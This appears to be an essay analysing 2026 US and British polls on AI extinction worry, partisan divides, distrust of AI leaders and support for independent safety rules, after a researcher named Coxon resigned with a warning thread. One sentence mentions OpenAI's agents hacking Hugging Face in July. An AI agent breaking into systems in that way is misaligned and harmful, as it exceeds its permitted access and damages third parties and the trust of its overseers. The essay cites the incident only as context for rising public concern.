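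YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives covers only two dates, so it can't show whether the gap opened before or after Coxon's resignation. Other polls suggest that some of the gap existed before the resignation. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers in August 2023. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Some respondents were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI. But in an April poll reported by Fox News (2026), 53% of Republican voters had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

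So Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts on 14 September can't have created the divide, though they may have widened it. One plausible cause is that Trump had been promoting the AI industry since he returned to office, which gave Democrats a reason to distrust it and Republicans a reason to be open to it. People also tend to worry less about the country's future when their own party is in power. Liberals' concern could therefore fall again under a Democratic president, even if AI were no safer.

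Two polls reported in September 2026 disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI, so most voters probably don't have firm views on which party should handle it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

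### Believing people they don't trust

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust and only 3% had a lot.

The industry was unpopular before September. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, 26% had a favourable view of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the people, institutions and countries in the poll, only Iran did worse. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people were not fans of the AI giants.

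In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned that the technology could kill everyone. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the leaders' products look more powerful or important.

People can reasonably distrust these leaders and still believe their warnings. A customer may dismiss a car manufacturer's safety claims as a sales pitch, but will probably believe its warning that the brakes might fail, and trust the manufacturer even less as a result. Similarly, a warning from Dario Amodei can make people worry about AI without making them want Anthropic to be in charge of it.

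This may be why outside supervision is so popular. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% against. Support for stopping development depends more on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who appear to support a pause would apparently be satisfied with less, which is a problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign for a worldwide halt.

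### Did the warnings cause the worry?

Comparing polls from before and after 8 September would not isolate the effect of Coxon's thread, because too much else happened. By the time Politico's pollsters began polling on 13 September, Americans had also heard from Evan Hubinger and Amodei, and Trump began posting about the hoax while people were still answering. Quinnipiac's participants had heard even more. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, so some people were probably becoming more worried before Coxon wrote anything.

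Concern can also change substantially without a famous warning. In YouGov's polls, it rose six points between March and June 2025. With about 1,100 people in each poll, the margin of error on that change would be nearly six points, so the rise could be partly chance. If a similar rise had followed a dramatic resignation, many commentators would have attributed it to the resignation.

Pollsters could measure the thread's effect with a survey that happened to be under way on 8 September. People who answered on the 7th and people who answered on the 9th should be similar apart from what they had just read, so a sudden difference between them would probably be due to Coxon, though it would show only the first day's reaction. Comparing people who said they had seen the thread with those who said they hadn't would be less reliable, because people who follow AI researchers on X were probably more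 worried, or more scornful, to begin with.

The effect of online hostility is even harder to detect. Conservatives' concern was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. Neither the warnings nor the attacks on them may have affected conservatives, or the warnings may have raised their concern by ten points and the attacks lowered it by ten. The polls would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could show Coxon's thread to randomly chosen people, include the hostile replies for only half of them, and then ask everyone the same questions. Hostility might also have discouraged people from speaking, which a poll about extinction would not measure.

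Repeating the same questions would at least show how opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 Americans on AI in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, and broke down the answers by party. It uses a panel recruited at random, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers. A third round would be worth comparing with these two, which predate the resignation, but it still couldn't separate Coxon's effect on opinion from that of other events that autumn.

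One of Quinnipiac's questions allows a comparison with the spring. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, little change from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published on 30 March. So the warnings don't seem to have turned people against AI in general. Someone can still find a chatbot useful at work while becoming more afraid of what future ones might do.

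It is still unclear how long the fear lasted. In mid-September, after a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry. In late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that the main concerns were privacy and trust, and that half of Britons were using AI every week. The fear of extinction may have faded, or the later poll may only have been about everyday use. Americans' concern fell in the year and a half after the pause letter, so some fading would not be surprising.
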